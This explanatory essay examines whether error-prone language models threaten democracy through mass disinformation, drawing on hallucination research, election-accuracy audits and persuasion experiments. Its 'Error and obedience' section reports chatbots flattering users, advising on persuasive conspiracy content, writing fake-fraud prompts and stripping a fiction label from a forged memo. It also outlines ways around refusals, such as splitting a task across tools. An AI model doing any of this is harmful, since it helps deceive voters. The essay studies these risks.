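# Can unreliable language models threaten democracy through mass disinformation?

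## The argument and the terms it uses

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write fluent text on almost any subject, within seconds and at very little cost, and some of it is false. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that this combination endangers society because propagandists could use such programs to flood public debate with falsehoods. Others had raised this worry before him, but his version is short enough to analyze closely.

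Marcus first posted the essay on his own site as *AI's Jurassic Park moment*. Scientific American then published an adaptation for general readers, *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, and Communications of the ACM published a version for computer scientists, *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022). In the ACM version, Marcus traced the threat to a combination of three facts: the models are unreliable, anyone can easily automate them to produce misinformation on an unprecedented scale, and they cost almost nothing to run.

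The essay relies heavily on two examples. In the first, a user asks why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, and a model may repeat the false assumption by replying that porcelain helps to balance the milk's nutritional content. The second came from Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". The reply cited a nonexistent study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, which it said had found that the COVID-19 vaccine works in about 2 people out of 100. Marcus attributed both failures to the same cause, writing in Scientific American that the systems contain "literally no mechanisms for checking the truth of what they say". But the porcelain answer could mislead an honest user, while the vaccine text could help a dishonest one mislead others. By early 2023, Marcus was listing accidental and deliberate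 misinformation as separate concerns in *The long shadow of GPT*.

Marcus thought the flood of misinformation had already begun. In November 2022, Meta released a language model named Galactica and withdrew it three days later, after reports that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many of them were wrong. Marcus reasoned that programmers mostly mean no harm and might stop if asked, but that governments that produce propaganda would not. He expected these governments to treat language models as "a new class of automatic weapons in their war on truth" and to use them to attack social media and build fake websites on a scale not seen before. He didn't expect the models' errors to hinder them.

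As remedies, Marcus proposed that platforms and search engines remove misleading machine-written text and verify accounts more strictly. He suggested that legislatures might have to treat misinformation somewhat like libel if someone produces it with enough malice and in enough volume. He also called for researchers to build a different kind of AI that combines language models with databases and formal reasoning so that it can check claims.

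The Scientific American article mentions elections but never uses the word "democracy". Marcus made the connection to democracy explicit on 16 May 2023, in remarks to a US Senate subcommittee that Time printed as *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*. He told the senators that the new systems would create "persuasive lies" on a scale never seen before, that outsiders would use them to affect elections, and that "Democracy itself is threatened." In an interview with the US broadcaster PBS the same day, he said the reason was that bad actors would soon be able to make practically unlimited misinformation for free.

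Taken together, these texts yield an argument of five premises, to which some people add a further step:

1. Language models write fluently but do not reliably tell true from false.
2. What they write can change minds.
3. They make propaganda so cheap that its volume alters the outcome.
4. Hostile actors will use them and gain by it.
5. The result damages democracy.
6. Such damage is an existential threat, meaning a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

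Marcus did not take step 6 in the essay. He used the word "existential" only about Stack Overflow, which would fail if worthless answers drove its users away. Premise 2 is also less developed in 2022 than it later became. Marcus wrote then that false output can sound "plausible and authoritative", but said little about how many readers would change their opinions because of it. The argument needs premise 2 if a propagandist wants the public to believe a particular lie, because that takes persuasion. It may not need the premise if the propagandist wants the public to give up on finding out what is true, because a large volume of false content may be enough for that.

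### Language models and the vocabulary of falsehood

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write and converse. Given the words "The capital of France is", the program assigns a probability to every possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers. According to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), developers train the network by trial and error on an immense amount of text, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers to bring its predictions closer to the words that actually follow. A second, much cheaper round of training on a small set of chosen examples can then teach the model a narrower skill, such as following instructions. Marcus was referring to the first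 round when he called these systems models of how people use words, as opposed to how the world works.

Who controls a model depends on how its developer releases it. Many companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can monitor what customers do and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. Meta at first released Galactica this way, which is one reason Marcus thought the technology could no longer be taken back.

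A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term similarly, as inaccurate or misleading information that a model generates and presents as factual. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

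Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Oakley's vaccine paragraph was not a hallucination in the sense above, because Oakley had requested disinformation, and it deceived nobody while it stayed in an e-mail between two researchers. If a propagandist posted it, knowing that the study was invented, it would be disinformation. If a worried parent then believed the post and passed it on, the parent would be spreading misinformation but not disinformation, though the words would be the same and the effect might be too. The porcelain answer began as a hallucination and would become misinformation as soon as a trusting reader repeated it.

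Usage varies somewhat. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* limits misinformation to false content shared without intent to harm, and uses a third term, malinformation, for genuine content shared in order to harm, such as leaked private letters. The broader sense of misinformation has a practical advantage, since outsiders often cannot tell what the person behind a post intended.

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or does. Goldstein and colleagues count an operation as one because it is covert or deceptive, whether its content is true or false. A case from August 2026 shows how much an influence operation can differ from disinformation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of users, very likely in Russia, who had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the "International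 Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. The investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of material published elsewhere. Many of the site's articles came from real academic work. One, on migration policy, was a genuine think-tank study that the site credited to an Australian professor of food chemistry. A reader could have learned something accurate from such an article, but the site deceived readers about who was publishing it and why, and the borrowed scholarship lent respectability to a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

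Disinformation can also be spread for money, by people who need not care what the public thinks about politics. Marcus mentioned, for example, a ring of fake websites claiming that the actress Mayim Bialik was selling cannabis-extract gummies.

### What "threaten democracy" can mean

Premise 5 is the vaguest of the set. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) defines democracy as a system in which the people hold political power and exercise it mainly by voting for representatives. The paper sorts the possible effects of AI into three classes. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices, material effects concern how elections and government operate, and foundational effects concern underlying principles such as accountability and the distribution of power. An argument about mass disinformation is mainly about epistemic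 effects. It leaves aside, for instance, the fear that AI will help governments watch their citizens or will concentrate wealth in a few companies. Even with this narrower scope, the premise can mean at least three different things.

Disinformation could threaten democracy most directly by changing votes, either because people choose a different candidate or because they stay at home. Before the New Hampshire primary of 2024, someone used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice in automated telephone calls that discouraged people from voting. Researchers could in principle count the votes affected. They look for a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people exposed to a message and a control group. They then ask whether an effect of that size could change an election result.

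Voters may also keep their own opinions but be misled about everyone else's. They had badly mistaken ideas about one another before language models arrived. Summerfield and colleagues cite survey findings that US Republicans think 32% of Democrats identify as LGBTQ, when the figure is 6%, and that Democrats think 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, when 2% do. Marcus has moved towards this version of the threat. In January 2026 he and 21 other researchers published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). An AI swarm is a large number of false online identities that post text written by a model and coordinate toward one operator's aim. A companion essay by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, locates the danger in the loss of independent voices. People look to their peers to learn which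 views are normal, so an operator with thousands of false identities can make a fringe opinion look common. This can work even if no post contains a false statement about the world, because the posts mislead people about how many others hold the opinion.

Disinformation can also do damage by eroding trust in any shared facts. Goldstein and colleagues separate the impact an operation has through its content from the impact it has by making people doubt whatever they see. Even poor propaganda that gets exposed can have the second kind of impact, because people who learn that fake accounts are everywhere may begin to suspect authentic sources too. A society with little trust then finds it harder to act together in a crisis and is more vulnerable to later propaganda. Marcus told senators that, according to a lawyer he had spoken to, defendants were starting to dismiss legitimate evidence as made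 up, and he added that "the more that happens, the more anybody can deny anything."

These meanings call for different evidence. An experiment in which machine-written messages barely change opinions is relevant to the fear about votes but has little bearing on the fear about trust. An operation that investigators expose within a week may persuade no one and still give the public another reason to be suspicious. Much of the disagreement over Marcus's argument arises because people have different harms in mind.

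### The worry before ChatGPT

AI developers themselves warned of this danger almost four years before Marcus's essay. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It was clumsy by later standards. It repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and produced a reasonable passage only about half the time even on familiar topics. OpenAI nevertheless held back the full model for fear of malicious use and published a much smaller one. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or faked posts on social media, and spam as possible malicious uses. It also warns that such technologies were reducing the cost of disinformation campaigns, an early form of premise 3. In May 2019 the company adopted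 what it called staged release. It published a somewhat larger version, shared the largest ones with selected partners, and planned to use the time between releases to see what people did with each. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, so holding the model back could at most delay its misuse.

Researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later studied the question together. They held a workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy in October 2021, and published their report (Goldstein and colleagues) in January 2023. They asked how language models would change who runs influence operations, the methods they use and the content they spread. Lower costs could draw in more propagandists, and one-to-one conversation with a chatbot could become a tactic. Foreign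 operators could write like locals, and investigators, who often catch a campaign because its accounts paste the same text repeatedly, would lose that clue. The researchers were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less confident about how propagandists would use them or how well they would succeed. The report lists as an open question when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available, though OpenAI had already released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

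## Whether language models can tell true from false

When Marcus called language models unreliable in 2022, he meant that they often state falsehoods and have no means of checking what they write. They still often state falsehoods, though errors have become rarer, at least on voting questions. His second claim was a fair description of ChatGPT at its release, but it no longer fits the chatbots most people use.

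### How training produces fluent errors

The first round of training penalizes a model for giving real text a low probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.1. If it gives "Paris" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Kalai and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes as the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text x from the training collection. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. The model learns to give "Paris" a high probability because people often write it there, and it can learn to give a popular misconception a high probability in the same way.

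Some theories of hallucination don't define facts by whether they are true. In a framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which hallucinates if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a mistake in Wikipedia would count as a fact.

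It is no surprise that a model trained on falsehoods repeats some of them. The less obvious result in the 2025 paper is that a model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof compares writing with an easier task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and a sorter that must label each one. A language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

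error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The first round of training also tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. So if a model can't sort true birthdays from false ones, it will get birthdays wrong when it writes.

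Language models have trouble telling true birthdays from false ones because birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling and punctuation from millions of examples, but it can't work out a birthday from a person's name. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in many documents, but a less famous person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first round of training.

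The errors are also fluent, because a model may have thoroughly learned the form of a sentence such as "She was born on 15 June" without having learned the date. Its prose sounds equally confident whether the date is right or wrong, so the style gives readers little help in spotting errors. Even Marcus may have misjudged one statement. In Scientific American, he gave an example of the models' geography errors in which a model said that Egypt is a transcontinental country because it lies in both Africa and Asia. That is correct, because the Sinai Peninsula is in Asia.

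None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of answers could handle a fixed set of questions, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This doesn't explain why commercial chatbots don't admit ignorance more often, even after a lot of further training.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the standard tests that developers use to compare their models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A model that guesses a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has no chance. A developer who tunes a model for high scores will therefore tend to produce one that guesses.

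Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to announce the charge in the question. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. If a model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. Suppose that t is 0.75. The penalty is then 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. At 75% confidence the two choices are equal, and at 90% answering earns 0.6 points on average. Under the usual marking, the model with 60% confidence would have expected to gain 0.6 points by answering, and it would have had no reason to hold back.

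The proposal works only if a model has some usable measure of its own confidence, and there is evidence that it does. Kalai and colleagues cite research finding that models' answers and internal network activity both carry signals about whether an answer is right. They also reprint a chart for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, showing that before its later training, its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. This counts against the strongest reading of Marcus's claim, because a model can hold information about its own reliability and still answer as if it were certain if its training didn't reward expressing doubt.

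The lower bound on errors after the first round of training is a theorem. The claim about tests is plausible but less well supported, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new marking to see whether it guessed less. Something similar may happen when people ask a chatbot to argue a political case. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the researcher David Rand suggests that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up.

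### What developers have added since 2022

Developers have made some progress toward the combined systems Marcus called for, mostly by connecting language models to other programs and training them to work through a problem before answering.

Web search has probably done more than any other method to improve chatbots' answers about current events. The chatbot queries a search engine, and the text of the pages it finds is added to the model's input. This helps with facts that are too recent or too rare for the model to have learned, but not if the pages are wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that models are still rewarded for guessing whenever a search fails to settle the question. Models also don't always make good use of the information available. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group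 that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six chatbots on voting questions with web search switched on, DeepSeek V4 Pro still based 20% of its English answers on past elections. Search can also bring in planted material. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated accusations from a Russia-linked fake video about a candidate for the US Senate.

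Chatbots do not always become more reliable on news over time. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Many chatbots now cite their sources, which leaves part of the checking to the reader. This helps if the link works and the page supports the claim. In a 2026 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, one response in three had a broken link or a misleading citation. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, said in an interview that many of the dead links led to federal government pages, and that the administration had taken down a lot of those pages (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information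 Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Citing more sources does not seem to make a chatbot more accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did about equally well, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources.

In step-by-step reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The question is hard because models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Reasoning helps here because the model can work out the answer from information it already has, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

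A model can also use other tools by writing an instruction for another program, such as a calculator, and then using the result. This deals with the faulty multiplication that Marcus complained about. But political disputes seldom depend on a calculation, and there is no program a chatbot can call to check whether a candidate took a bribe.

A chatbot in 2026 can look things up, cite its sources, and correct its own reasoning, so the claim that language models have "literally no mechanisms for checking" is out of date. But it may not do any of these things on a given question, and most of them depend on the quality of what other people have published.

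### How accurate chatbots were in 2026

Hallucinations still do damage in settings such as courts, where accuracy is supposed to matter most. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) cites a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which contained 2,199 entries in October 2026. This count shows that the problem persists but gives no error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI and got right. Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions with known answers. Several groups ran such tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

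Kevin Greene of Princeton University got the most favorable result when he audited chatbots and the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. He asked them when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95%. Some models refused to answer election questions. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and the language of the question also affected whether Google offered a summary.

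Chatbots appeared to do much worse in the ISD test. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots 15 ordinary voting questions and 5 loaded ones about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. They used the default free models. On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the overall figure dropped to 55%, and Muse Spark's to 38%.

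Much of the gap between 71% and Princeton's figures probably comes from how ISD marked answers. Its analysts marked down answers that were essentially correct but left out a requirement, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity, that could lose someone their vote if they missed it. About 16% of the English answers failed for this reason, while 12% were outdated or plainly wrong. ISD had also picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of controversy, where models were more likely to make mistakes. It asked each question only once, and a model can give different answers to the same question, so small differences between the chatbots mean little.

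A 12% rate of misleading answers is still high for questions about how to vote. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November 2026, which is a day late. A voter who relied on that answer would have missed the election, even though no one had set out to deceive them.

Chatbots made more errors on questions about political news than on questions about voting procedure. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), almost 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted as bias or a poor source. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that researchers in Scotland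 found a similar error rate before the election there in May 2026. Chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly, mixing up candidates and misstating the rules on identification.

Results were even worse in early 2024. In tests described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, reviewers judged nearly half of Claude's answers to voters' questions inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. The 2026 tests used different questions and marking, so the comparison is rough. But States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, also found that accuracy was improving, although answers remained incomplete and inconsistent. Fewer than half of the nearly 1,000 responses its researchers collected between the fall of 2025 and the winter of 2026 directed voters to their state's official election website.

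For now these errors reach a limited audience. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Many more people, 60% according to De la Fuente and colleagues, read AI summaries in search results, sometimes without looking for them.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Marcus also wrote in Scientific American that language models were "poor at fighting misinformation". The recent evidence goes against this, at least for familiar false claims.

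Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. The researchers posed as people inclined to believe that US elections are rigged, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They raised common claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, and pushed back when the chatbots disagreed. Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to flatter users and adopt their opinions. The chatbots did flatter the researchers, for instance by praising their patriotism, but every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory.

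The details were less reliable than the verdicts. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asked Claude whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker. Claude rejected the idea and explained the safeguards that make it implausible, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, though no state requires this. The error doesn't undermine the answer, but a suspicious reader who spotted it might dismiss the rest.

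ISD's loaded questions produced a similar result. No model affirmed a misleading claim more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark and Gemini gave vague or hedged answers to about a fifth of the questions. The models refuted misleading claims about as often in Spanish as in English, even though they had done much worse in Spanish on questions about voting procedure. This may be because fact-checkers have written about voting machines and mail ballots for years, giving the models plenty of good material to learn from or find, while a county's new deadline may appear on a single web page.

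That would also mean that chatbots are worse at recognizing new falsehoods. Norden accepts this concern but considers it less serious because conspiracy theories about elections mostly repeat the same themes. His argument is reasonable for claims about the voting system, but it is weaker for a new accusation against a particular candidate, which no fact-checker has examined yet.

Even an accurate fact-checker is of little use to someone who doesn't pay attention. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes trials in three countries of a chatbot designed to teach people to check claims themselves. One US participant saw an image with the claim that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. When the chatbot asked what the image showed, the participant answered, "I believe that was a good topic."

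The Brennan Center's results were much worse for images. Its researchers showed the chatbots AI-made pictures of election fraud and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had made themselves. Some described them as photographs by real people or connected them with events that had never happened. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required companies to put a digital label in the images their tools generate, which should make the task easy. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for the labels. Norden said Gemini was the only one in the later tests that read them. Gemini also became more cautious, telling users what the label showed and advising them to look for other evidence.

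### Error and obedience

Marcus's examples mix three different failings. Sometimes a model lacks the information, as with an obscure birthday. Sometimes it has access to the information but doesn't check it, as when chatbots were given a labeled image and didn't read the label. And sometimes it writes a falsehood because a user asked for one, as ChatGPT did for Oakley. More knowledge helps with the first failing and more consistent checking helps with the second, but neither helps with the third.

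A thought experiment shows how much the difference matters. In it, a model is either often wrong or almost always right, and either obeys every request or refuses to write propaganda.

| | Obeys every request | Refuses to write propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| **Often wrong** | Misleads honest users by accident; writes propaganda for anyone who asks | Misleads honest users by accident; gives propagandists little |
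| **Almost always right** | Serves honest users well; writes propaganda for anyone who asks | Serves honest users well; gives propagandists little |

ChatGPT in 2022 was near the top left of the table. Better training and web search move a model down the table, which is good for the parent who asks about porcelain in breast milk. These improvements don't stop a propagandist from getting what he wants, and may even help him. A model with accurate information about which agency runs an election, what its letterhead looks like and who signs its memos can produce a more convincing fake. Norden saw something like this in the Brennan Center's tests, where image tools added government seals and real officials that nobody had requested.

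Those tests also show that commercial chatbots can recognize a claim as false and still help people promote it. The chatbots that had rejected every conspiracy theory would all give advice on how to make content about the same theories as convincing as possible. The researchers then asked for 100 ready-made prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots refused, on the grounds that this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts after noting that some of the material could lead to civil unrest. When the researchers fed such prompts to image, video and audio tools, every tool produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a drop box with ballots and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

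Versions of the same product can also differ in which requests they refuse. A slower version of ChatGPT refused to forge a memo from the Department of Homeland Security and offered one marked as fictional instead. When the researchers gave this memo to the faster version, it removed the mark at once. By October OpenAI had fixed this, and ChatGPT was responding to such requests with cartoons. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, retested six image generators that month and found real improvement at only one company. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI now produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

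Premise 1 therefore supports the fear of accidental misinformation, which weakens as error rates fall. The fear of deliberate misuse depends instead on models following instructions, so it would remain even if they stopped hallucinating. Marcus thought the models' unreliability was "not an obstacle, but a virtue" for propagandists. It could help someone who only wants to spread confusion and doesn't care which falsehoods come out, but even they don't need hallucinations, because an accurate model that follows instructions can write a thousand contradictory stories on request. Someone who wants the public to believe one particular lie is better off with a model that doesn't hallucinate.

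Refusals are also easier to get around than the right-hand column of the table suggests. A propagandist can ask for something that looks innocent, retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, or divide the work between tools. When the Brennan Center's researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead of ballots. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to change the letters to ballots, which it did.

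## How well fluent models persuade, and what falsehood adds

Premise 2 of Marcus's argument is that text written by language models can change minds. Researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people and found that a few minutes of conversation with a model shifts political opinions, and that part of the shift remains a month later. But the participants had agreed to take part and paid attention. Falsehood also explains less of the effect than one might expect.

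### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually recruit people online, ask them to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and then randomly assign them to one of several groups. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical experiment, on whether immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. One group chatted with an AI chatbot that argued in favor, another watched a short video of a human advocate, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics.

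Random assignment should make the groups much alike at the start, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the message. If average agreement with a statement ends up at 50 in the control group and 59 in the group that talked to the chatbot, the persuasive effect is 9 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 90. The effect doesn't mean that 9% of people switched sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement.

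Some experiments have no control group. Researchers may instead compare people after one chatbot has argued for a candidate to some of them and another has argued for the opponent to the rest, which gives roughly double the effect of persuasion in one direction. Or they may compare each person's answers before and after the conversation, assuming that opinions don't drift much in a few minutes. Figures from these designs can't be compared directly.

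### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The most extensive evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (Science, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

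Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a message it wrote. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message in the United States, but their studies were smaller, and a difference of about 3 points is easy to miss in a small sample. The figures for plain text are also relevant to Marcus's argument, because he worried about posts and fake websites, which mostly aren't interactive.

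A month after the first experiment, the researchers questioned participants again and found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the original effect was 9 points, between 3 and 4 points were left.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. The later rounds of training could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers would expect a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a model trained with 100 times the computation of the largest they tested.

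The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Training open-weight models to imitate successful conversations from the first experiment made no significant difference. Choosing among several draft replies worked better, adding 2.3 points on average. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. An early version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues reports that this method raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a propagandist could do the same without any AI company knowing.

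Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, though people have commonly feared this tactic since the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of swaying votes in 2016 with messages aimed at particular personalities. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases also age, gender, party and other details. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

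The model's instructions made a bigger difference. The researchers tried eight, including a basic one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, which raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks people about their own experiences and listens to them.

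The successful methods all led models to make more checkable claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all the conditions tested. Fluency alone is therefore a poor explanation for these results. A language model can produce relevant claims on almost any subject within seconds, which few human debaters can do.

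Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using all the most effective methods at once would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. The newest models in their study date from the first half of 2025. Later research has compared models with skilled people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the models were more persuasive.

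### Voters in three elections

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about one of 707 policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Nature published the same month. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

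Americans who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, between chatbots for Pierre Poilievre and Mark Carney, and 9.9 points in Poland, between chatbots for Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski. Because these figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, a single chatbot probably moved people about half as much on average.

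Even so, the effects look large compared with those of political campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The chatbots were most persuasive with people who opposed the candidate they promoted. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

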